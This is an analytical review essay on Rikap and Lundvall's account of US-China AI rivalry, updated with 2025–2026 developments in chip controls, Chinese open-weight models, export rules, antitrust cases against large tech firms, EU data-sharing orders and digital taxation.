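Despite this co-evolution, the companies also work across borders. Kai Jia, Martin Kenney and John Zysman (2018) mapped how Chinese platform companies expanded abroad, and Lundvall and Rikap cite them as believing that these companies were still mainly national. Lundvall and Rikap object that 37% of Alibaba's scientific papers and 30% of Tencent's had a US-based co-author. Only 5% of Google's papers had a co-author based in China.

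The contrast is weaker than it looks. Microsoft's share was 24%, and it wrote 4,110 papers with China-based co-authors, compared with the 445 that Alibaba and Tencent together wrote with US-based ones. Three of the seven centres in Alibaba's research arm, DAMO Academy, were in the United States. If the count includes employees there, some of the US-based co-authors were Alibaba's own staff. Their papers would show that Alibaba did research abroad, but not that it depended on American organisations.

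Lundvall and Rikap also accept that Alibaba and Tencent sold their services and collected their data mainly in China. The companies' research was international, however, so both views may be partly right.

Foreign investors held large stakes in Alibaba and Tencent but did not necessarily control them. In early 2021 the Japanese investor SoftBank held about a quarter of Alibaba, and the South African company Naspers held 31% of Tencent. In 2011 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, moved Alipay into a mainly Chinese-owned company to secure the state's approval, even though SoftBank and Yahoo, then Alibaba's main shareholders, objected.

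### Other explanations of the rivalry

Rikap and Lundvall trace the worsening conflict between the two countries to a struggle over who can shape future technologies and profit from them. Others put more weight on security and ideology. IGCC's *Democracies and Autocracies Compete to Rule the Digital World* presents the legal scholar Anu Bradford's account, in which a market-led American model competes with a state-led Chinese one. Heeks and He (2024), in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, review literature comparing today's rivalry with the US-Soviet one. Hine and Floridi (2022), in *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, are wary of treating the conflict as a clash of civilisations, which they think relies too heavily on present-day politics.

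The US government resisted Japan's rise even though Japan was a democracy and an American ally, so a challenge to technological leadership can be enough to cause conflict. But the US mainly pressed Japan to open its market and did not try to cut off its access to advanced chips. Security and ideology probably explain much of the difference from how it treats China. Lundvall and Rikap acknowledge this when they write that Americans see China as a far more serious threat because of its size and political system.

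Jongho Lee and Keun Lee (2021) examined how general and radical new technologies in US patents were, and how quickly one replaced another, and found no clear sign of a radical break. This raises a different problem. If AI mostly continues earlier computing, the leader's existing strengths keep their value and China has less opportunity to catch up. Lundvall and Rikap partly avoid this objection by treating AI as a second phase of the same revolution. But China's trouble with chips is what one would expect if Lee and Lee are right, since chips were the main product of the first phase and were still indispensable in the second.

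### Chips after 2021

Rikap and Lundvall were right that chips would be the main way for the United States to put pressure on China, but they were less clear about how firmly it would use this power. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan with the tagline "Winning the Race". Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that the administration also decided to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China, which dismayed national security experts in Washington. That decision is hard to explain by security alone. It fits better with the book's picture of a state that serves its companies' interests as well as its own, although Nvidia is not one of the nine companies.

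In 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by China's SMIC. TSMC had begun mass-producing chips of that generation in 2018. By this measure China was about five years behind, not ten, though making such a chip is easier than making it cheaply and in large numbers.

The best Chinese AI models were only months behind the best American ones in late 2026, which is also indirect evidence that the controls have slowed China less than their supporters hoped. It does not prove that Chinese chips had caught up, because developers can use foreign chips, train more efficiently or learn from the outputs of American models.

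### Giving the models away

Open-weight models are the hardest case for the book's framework. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and once its developer publishes them, anyone can download and run the model. Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models, and newer Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish theirs.

American companies have adopted Chinese open weight models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published an investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reports that the three companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The models were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise.

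The committees' Republican chairmen believe that China is deliberately making other countries dependent. They cite an instruction from the State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models. Their report is partly a campaign document. The accompanying press release, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), has a headline about China trying to get US companies "addicted". The investigators found that much of the use is hard to track, so the extent of any dependence is uncertain.

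Rikap and Lundvall described how a tech giant can profit from free software when its tools become a standard, but they expected the company to keep the trained algorithm, the asset they considered most valuable. Open weights give that algorithm away. They also break the data loop, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers does not have to send any data back to the developer.

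In 2021, Chinese companies seemed unlikely to be the ones that would share their AI openly. Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon (2021), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of the Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, found that Western AI libraries, the toolkits for building models, relied mostly on open source, while Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent sold theirs by subscription. By 2026, however, the best open models were Chinese, while the best American models were closed.

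A plausible explanation for the free models is that Chinese companies are still catching up. A company with the best model can charge for it, but one that is slightly behind may gain more from winning users. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, made a similar point to Smalley about China's strategy. Alibaba can also earn money by renting out the computers that run its free models.

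If the companies later start charging, the outcome will be closer to what Rikap and Lundvall expected. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. But a developer can't take back versions it has already released, which limits its power over existing users.

### China restricts its own exports

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Rong (荣, 2026) reports in *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine South Reviews, that the restrictions would cover a large model's core technology if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten best.

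The controls would cover transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and the installation of unpublished models on foreign servers, but people abroad could still use Chinese models online. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so Rong expects little effect on DeepSeek's open model or the open versions of Qwen. Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 would not be exempt. The rules might encourage developers to publish their weights. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas.

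China had already prohibited the sale of one AI start-up in April 2026. Manus, which developed an AI agent in China, had moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Facebook's owner, Meta, for at least $2 billion. In August 2026, Manus announced that it would stay independent.

Rikap and Lundvall anticipated this kind of policy. They wrote that both governments restrict rivals' access to critical resources, and they saw buying start-ups as a major way for American tech giants to acquire knowledge. In their account, China mostly kept foreign companies out and tried to learn from abroad. By 2026 it also had its own technology to protect. The exemption for open models fits their account less well, because it gives rivals some of the most advanced Chinese technology for free.

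### Washington and Anthropic

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, an American company, withdraw its two most advanced models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the withdrawal apparently followed a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's backers, about a way around the models' safeguards. The department allowed the models back on 1 July.

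The legal basis was doubtful; according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the export regulations were a strained fit. A Biden-era rule would have created a category for model weights, but the Trump administration itself had rescinded it in May 2025. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes the system that has since emerged as de facto licensing. The government calls it voluntary and has not published the rules.

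The episode resembles the Ant Group affair, since in both cases a government abruptly stopped a leading company from doing business. Rikap and Lundvall expected such clashes, but in the United States they looked for them in antitrust cases against the largest platforms. Anthropic is not one of their nine companies, and the stated concern was security rather than market power, so the case somewhat favours the rival explanation. Transformer also raises the possibility that the administration simply wanted to hurt a company it disliked, a motive neither theory would need to explain.

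The government could make Anthropic withdraw its models because Anthropic keeps the weights private. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Nobody can recall the Chinese models that American companies have already downloaded. The House chairmen instead proposed to bar such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build an American alternative. Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open-source models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

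## What the race means for other countries, and the proposed remedies

Most governments have neither a tech giant to support nor a chip industry to use against rivals. They usually respond to the AI race by funding research, training specialists, supporting start-ups and encouraging companies to adopt AI. Rikap and Lundvall argue that these policies can make a country more dependent on the tech giants if it does little else.

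Rikap and Lundvall discuss UNCTAD's 2019 advice that developing countries invest in education, infrastructure and digital entrepreneurship, and the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI, which proposed more venture capital, research and training. They think the Commission overlooked who would benefit, and that it might spend taxpayers' money on knowledge that American companies then absorb.

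### Five ways the benefits leave

Chapter 8 lists five channels. If a country pays for excellent research, its universities become attractive partners for the tech giants, which seldom share ownership of their patents. The companies can also hire the best researchers. Even the US government loses people this way, including the head of its National Institute of Mental Health, who left for Alphabet in 2015.

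Start-ups that a government supports can end up being sold to a foreign tech giant. In their article on knowledge predation, Rikap and Lundvall report that Google bought companies from India, Brazil and Ukraine, while Amazon bought the Polish voice-technology company Ivona and two Indian payment start-ups. A foreign tech giant with a local office may also come to dominate a government programme meant to help local universities and companies innovate together, though Chapter 8 gives no example of this.

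The last channel is demand for cloud services. A hospital or factory that starts using AI will probably rent the computing power, and often the algorithm, from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. A country that succeeds in spreading AI therefore pays these companies more.

Rikap and Lundvall do not estimate how much of a research budget is lost through these channels, or what is gained in return. A hospital that diagnoses patients better benefits even if it rents the software from Microsoft. The sale of a start-up can also leave money and experience in its home country. Skype's engineers worked largely in Estonia, and after eBay bought the company in 2005, former employees founded and financed other Estonian start-ups.

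Rikap and Lundvall accept that education and infrastructure may be necessary. They also note that other regions did well in the first phase of the ICT revolution by using microelectronics, even though Silicon Valley dominated the industry. They expect AI to be different, partly because it affects every sector, including health and education. They therefore make a stronger case about who will own AI than about who can benefit from using it.

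### Blocs or a bargain

Rikap and Lundvall contrast two futures. In the one they consider more likely, other regions copy the techno-nationalism of the United States and China, and the world splits into technological blocs. The EU would need to become a stronger federation and give up some of its attachment to open markets. It has one big success to build on, the aircraft maker Airbus, which European governments supported because they feared a Boeing monopoly. Africa and Latin America would need closer regional integration, since a small market produces little data. Their governments might also play the two powers off against each other to obtain technology. Rikap and Lundvall see a major risk of military confrontation in such a world.

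In the other future, the rest of the world would force the United States and China to cooperate again. Countries would give access to their data and receive knowledge, including algorithms, in return.

This bargain requires many countries to act together, because no single one (except perhaps India) has enough data to insist on terms. It also assumes their data are worth a lot to AI developers. The success of OpenAI and Anthropic, which started without a platform's private data, suggests that data give these countries less bargaining power than Rikap and Lundvall hoped. Countries can now get some of the knowledge from Chinese open-weight models without any bargain, although they still need computers to run them.

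### Would a break-up help?

Rikap and Lundvall doubt both of the usual remedies for corporate power, antitrust and privacy law. They regard web search as a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve better than several. Ten search engines would each learn from fewer searches than a single one would, so all ten might be worse. They also suspect that the parts of a broken-up company would keep sharing data. But they do not want to leave the monopoly in private hands on its present terms, and they worry that a nationalised search engine would help governments spy on people. They call this a dilemma and ask for "imagination and boldness".

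Supporters of break-ups can reasonably reply that they rarely propose splitting a search engine into ten. In its case over advertising technology, the US Justice Department wanted Google to sell its ad exchange, where advertisers bid for space on websites, and the software that publishers use to manage that space. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) explains that a court had found that Google unlawfully tied the two together. A sale would end the conflict of interest that comes from owning both, without reducing the search data available to Google's algorithms.

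The alternative is to let Google keep everything and supervise its conduct. The department's lawyers warned that Google could then manipulate its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect", according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). That warning applies equally to the regulated monopoly Rikap and Lundvall prefer for search. Antitrust authorities can also close one of the five channels by stopping tech giants from buying start-ups.

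On 2 September 2026 the American judge Leonie Brinkema refused to order the sale and told Google to change its conduct instead. A year earlier another judge, Amit Mehta, had refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser after finding that the company held an illegal monopoly in search. Alphabet's share price then rose by 45%.

Both sides have appealed against Mehta's decisions. Google argues that people choose its search engine freely and that it faces "well-funded start-ups" (Mulholland, *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, 2026). If chatbots can draw users away from Google, search is less of a natural monopoly than Rikap and Lundvall believed. The Justice Department and a group of states want the lower court to consider harsher remedies, according to MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026).

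The other American cases are also unfinished:

- **Meta** won at trial in November 2025. In MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asks an appeals court to reinstate the case, which concerns the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.
- **Amazon** is due to face the FTC in a trial in Seattle on 29 March 2027, reports Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, although the two sides have argued over a delay. The FTC and 22 states also sued Amazon around the end of August 2026, alleging that it overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion (Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*).
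- **Apple** was in early settlement talks with the Justice Department in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Apple in Early Settlement Talks With DOJ Over Antitrust Case* (2026). In October the two were still fighting over documents.

The EU has been more willing to consider a break-up but has not ordered one. It fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over advertising technology, and its preliminary view was that only a sale would solve the problem (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*). A year later, it had still not decided whether to require a sale.

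In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million, partly for favouring its own services in search results. In 2017 it had fined Google €2.42 billion for much the same conduct. The new fine equals about one day of Google's advertising sales, so Rikap and Lundvall were right to worry that fines would be too small to matter. They also warned that Washington might punish European governments for restraining American companies. Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the fine while the US government was preparing new tariffs.

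The EU gave Apple and Meta smaller fines in April 2025, of €500 million and €200 million. Amazon avoided a fine in 2022 by promising not to use independent sellers' private data to compete with them. That promise addresses the data loop more directly than any of the fines.

### Privacy and shared data

Rikap and Lundvall object that privacy law encourages people to think of data as private property, when much of it describes a relationship. A patient's record also contains information about the doctor, clinic and laboratory, and a purchase involves a seller as well as a buyer. They add that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits some abuses but does not stop the tech giants from collecting data.

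The property argument goes too far, because the GDPR gives people rights to see, correct and delete their data but doesn't make that data property they can sell. Rikap and Lundvall's complaint about weak enforcement in Ireland, where most American tech giants have their European base, was fairer. The Irish regulator did fine Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, but only after its European counterparts overruled it.

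Some campaigners want to open the companies' data to everyone. Rikap and Lundvall expect that this would help the tech giants most, since they have the best algorithms and the most computers. Rikap and Lundvall therefore propose also opening the algorithms trained on the data and building public infrastructure to run them.

The EU is about to try something in between. On 16 July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to share anonymised search data with competitors under the Digital Markets Act, starting in January 2027. Competitors will receive daily records of what people searched for and clicked on, at prices based on cost. *Europe requires Google to share data* (Davison, 2026) puts Google's share of European search at about 89%. Google had wanted to remove more than 90% of unique queries from the shared data, according to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026).

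Only Google has to share its data, so the order partly avoids the problem Rikap and Lundvall describe. It also weakens their case for a single search engine, since several companies could now learn from the same searches. But OpenAI could also gain access, according to The News International's *Google ordered to open search data to AI rivals under EU rules* (2026), so much of the benefit may go to another large American company. The order covers Google's data but not its algorithms.

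It also runs into the difficulty with data about relationships, because people often search for other people. Talus (2026), the chair of the European Data Protection Board, points out in a letter to the Commission that the required anonymisation protects only the person searching. The GDPR still applies to anyone named in the query.

### Taxing revenue and data

Rikap and Lundvall propose taxing the tech giants' revenue rather than their profits, because companies can shift profits to low-tax countries or reduce them on paper. They write that Amazon "barely declares profits", although its market value rose by about 1,789% in a decade. They also suggest taxing shareholders on the rise in a company's value and limiting share buybacks.

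The example is out of date, since Amazon reported a net profit of $59 billion for 2024. A revenue tax also falls more heavily on companies with low margins. At 3%, it takes a tenth of the profit of a company with a 30% margin, but all the profit of one with a 3% margin.

Politics has been the greater obstacle. Canada had a 3% tax on the revenue of large digital companies but dropped it in June 2025, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. In their article, Rikap and Lundvall had warned that the United States was ready to sanction countries that tried to limit its tech giants.

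Rikap and Lundvall considered the global minimum tax on corporate profits too weak, partly because it would apply only to companies with margins above 10% and so miss Amazon. They seem to have confused it with another part of the same negotiation, a plan to let countries tax part of a company's profits where its customers are. That plan had the 10% threshold, and it stalled. The minimum tax of 15% covers groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million, whatever their margin. Over 130 countries agreed to it in October 2021, and EU members began to apply it in 2024. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American groups from its main cross-border rules, so the tax did turn out to be weak against American tech giants, though not for the reason given in the book.

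Rikap and Lundvall described the European Commission's dispute with Apple over Irish tax breaks as unsettled. In September 2024 the EU's highest court sided with the Commission and ruled that Apple had to pay Ireland €13 billion.

Rikap and Lundvall's most original proposal is a global tax on databases that companies build from other people's data. They compare these companies to landowners who live off rent. The rate would rise with the size of the database, and if a company did not disclose the size, the authorities would estimate it from the floor area of its data centres. Rikap and Lundvall want the tax collected globally because the United States had 40% of the world's largest data centres. They suggest dividing the revenue among countries by internet penetration or, preferably, in a way that favours poorer countries. Dividing it by internet penetration would favour rich countries, where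 a larger share of the population is online.

Floor area is a poor measure of data. Suppose a company with a storage centre and a company with an AI training centre both pay $1,000 per square metre. The figures below are invented but technically realistic. A petabyte is a million gigabytes.

| | Storage centre | AI training centre |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 10,000 m² | 10,000 m² |
| Data held | 20,000 petabytes | 1,000 petabytes |
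| Electrical power | 20 megawatts | 200 megawatts |
| Tax | $10 million | $10 million |
| Tax per petabyte | $500 | $10,000 |
| Tax per megawatt | $500,000 | $50,000 |

The two companies pay the same, although one holds twenty times as much data and the other uses ten times as much power. Either could cut its bill by packing more equipment into each room. A cloud company would also pay for data that belong to its customers. Metering electricity would measure computing better, but neither method measures the data's value. A few petabytes of search records may be worth more than a huge archive of old videos.

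### Public clouds, platforms and prizes

Rikap and Lundvall advise poorer countries not to wait for a global agreement. A government could require tech giants to transfer the technology for building data centres on state-owned infrastructure, store data locally and pay for the data they take. China's early joint ventures show how hard it is to make foreign companies hand over technology.

Rikap and Lundvall see a "small window of opportunity" for clouds and platforms run by the state or cooperatives where the tech giants are not yet well established. They mention FiqueNoLar, a delivery service in northern Brazil, where the most popular private apps did not operate. They also support public platforms in markets that already have a strong private one. One example is Correo Compras, an online marketplace that Argentina's state postal company announced in 2020, which had to compete with MercadoLibre,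 the region's own e-commerce giant. They concede that such latecomers have less chance of attracting enough users.

Public alternatives can attract users, as Brazil's instant-payment system, Pix, shows, though the usual objection is that they cost too much and nobody uses them. The central bank launched Pix in November 2020 and required large banks to offer it, and within a few years most Brazilian adults were using it. But a state marketplace has no comparable way to bring in sellers and shoppers.

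Even a popular public system can leave foreign companies in a strong position. India's banks jointly own the organisation that runs UPI, the country's main system for mobile payments. But in 2025, people made more than four-fifths of UPI payments through two apps, Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe.

Cost is a bigger problem for public clouds. The EuroStack plan, which a group around the economist Francesca Bria published in 2025, estimated that a European alternative to American digital technology would cost about €300 billion over ten years. Amazon alone invested more than $100 billion in 2025.

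Rikap and Lundvall would also replace some patents with publicly financed prizes. A government would pay the inventor once, and everyone could then use the invention. Prizes suit vaccines because officials can say in advance what a vaccine should do. A prize for a general-purpose AI model is harder to define because people will use the model in ways nobody has thought of yet.

### Digital sovereignty since 2025

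Many governments now share Rikap and Lundvall's worry about dependence and pursue what they call "digital sovereignty". In 2025 the European Commission set out to raise €20 billion for up to five "AI gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. India subsidises access to tens of thousands of AI chips for its researchers and start-ups. Both programmes provide infrastructure, which goes beyond the training and research grants that Rikap and Lundvall criticised. But most of the chips come from the American company Nvidia, and a tech giant can still buy a start-up that used them.

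American cloud companies also sell services marketed as sovereign. In January 2026 Amazon opened a "European Sovereign Cloud" in Germany, which it runs separately from its other data centres. A policy meant to reduce Europe's dependence on these companies has created a new market for one of them, much as we would expect from the fifth channel.

Rikap's later proposals are more ambitious than the book's. *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* (2024), a paper she wrote with Cédric Durand and others, proposes that international non-profit consortia provide computing power and that new public institutions govern search engines and AI models as shared resources. Governments would help create demand by buying through a public marketplace. Their purchases would answer part of the objection about users, since governments are large customers, and sharing the work among countries would spread the cost. Unlike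 most official programmes, the plan does not try to create European or Indian tech giants, which would also be intellectual monopolies under the book's theory.

### Workers and citizens

Rikap and Lundvall do not expect governments to do any of this without pressure. They want unions to look beyond wages to what companies build and for whom. Their main example is Google, where employees in 2018 stopped a plan for a censored search engine in China and the renewal of an AI contract with the Pentagon. They also want citizens' organisations to oversee how public platforms use data, and they call for a "new Enlightenment" in which people everywhere learn how AI works and who controls it.

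Google's employees have had less influence since their victories in 2018. The company dismissed about 50 people in 2024 after protests against a contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. Workers at an Amazon warehouse in New York voted in 2022 to form the company's first American union, but Amazon contested the result. The 2018 victories at Google may have depended on how much the company needed its engineers, whose bargaining power shrinks as AI writes more of the code.
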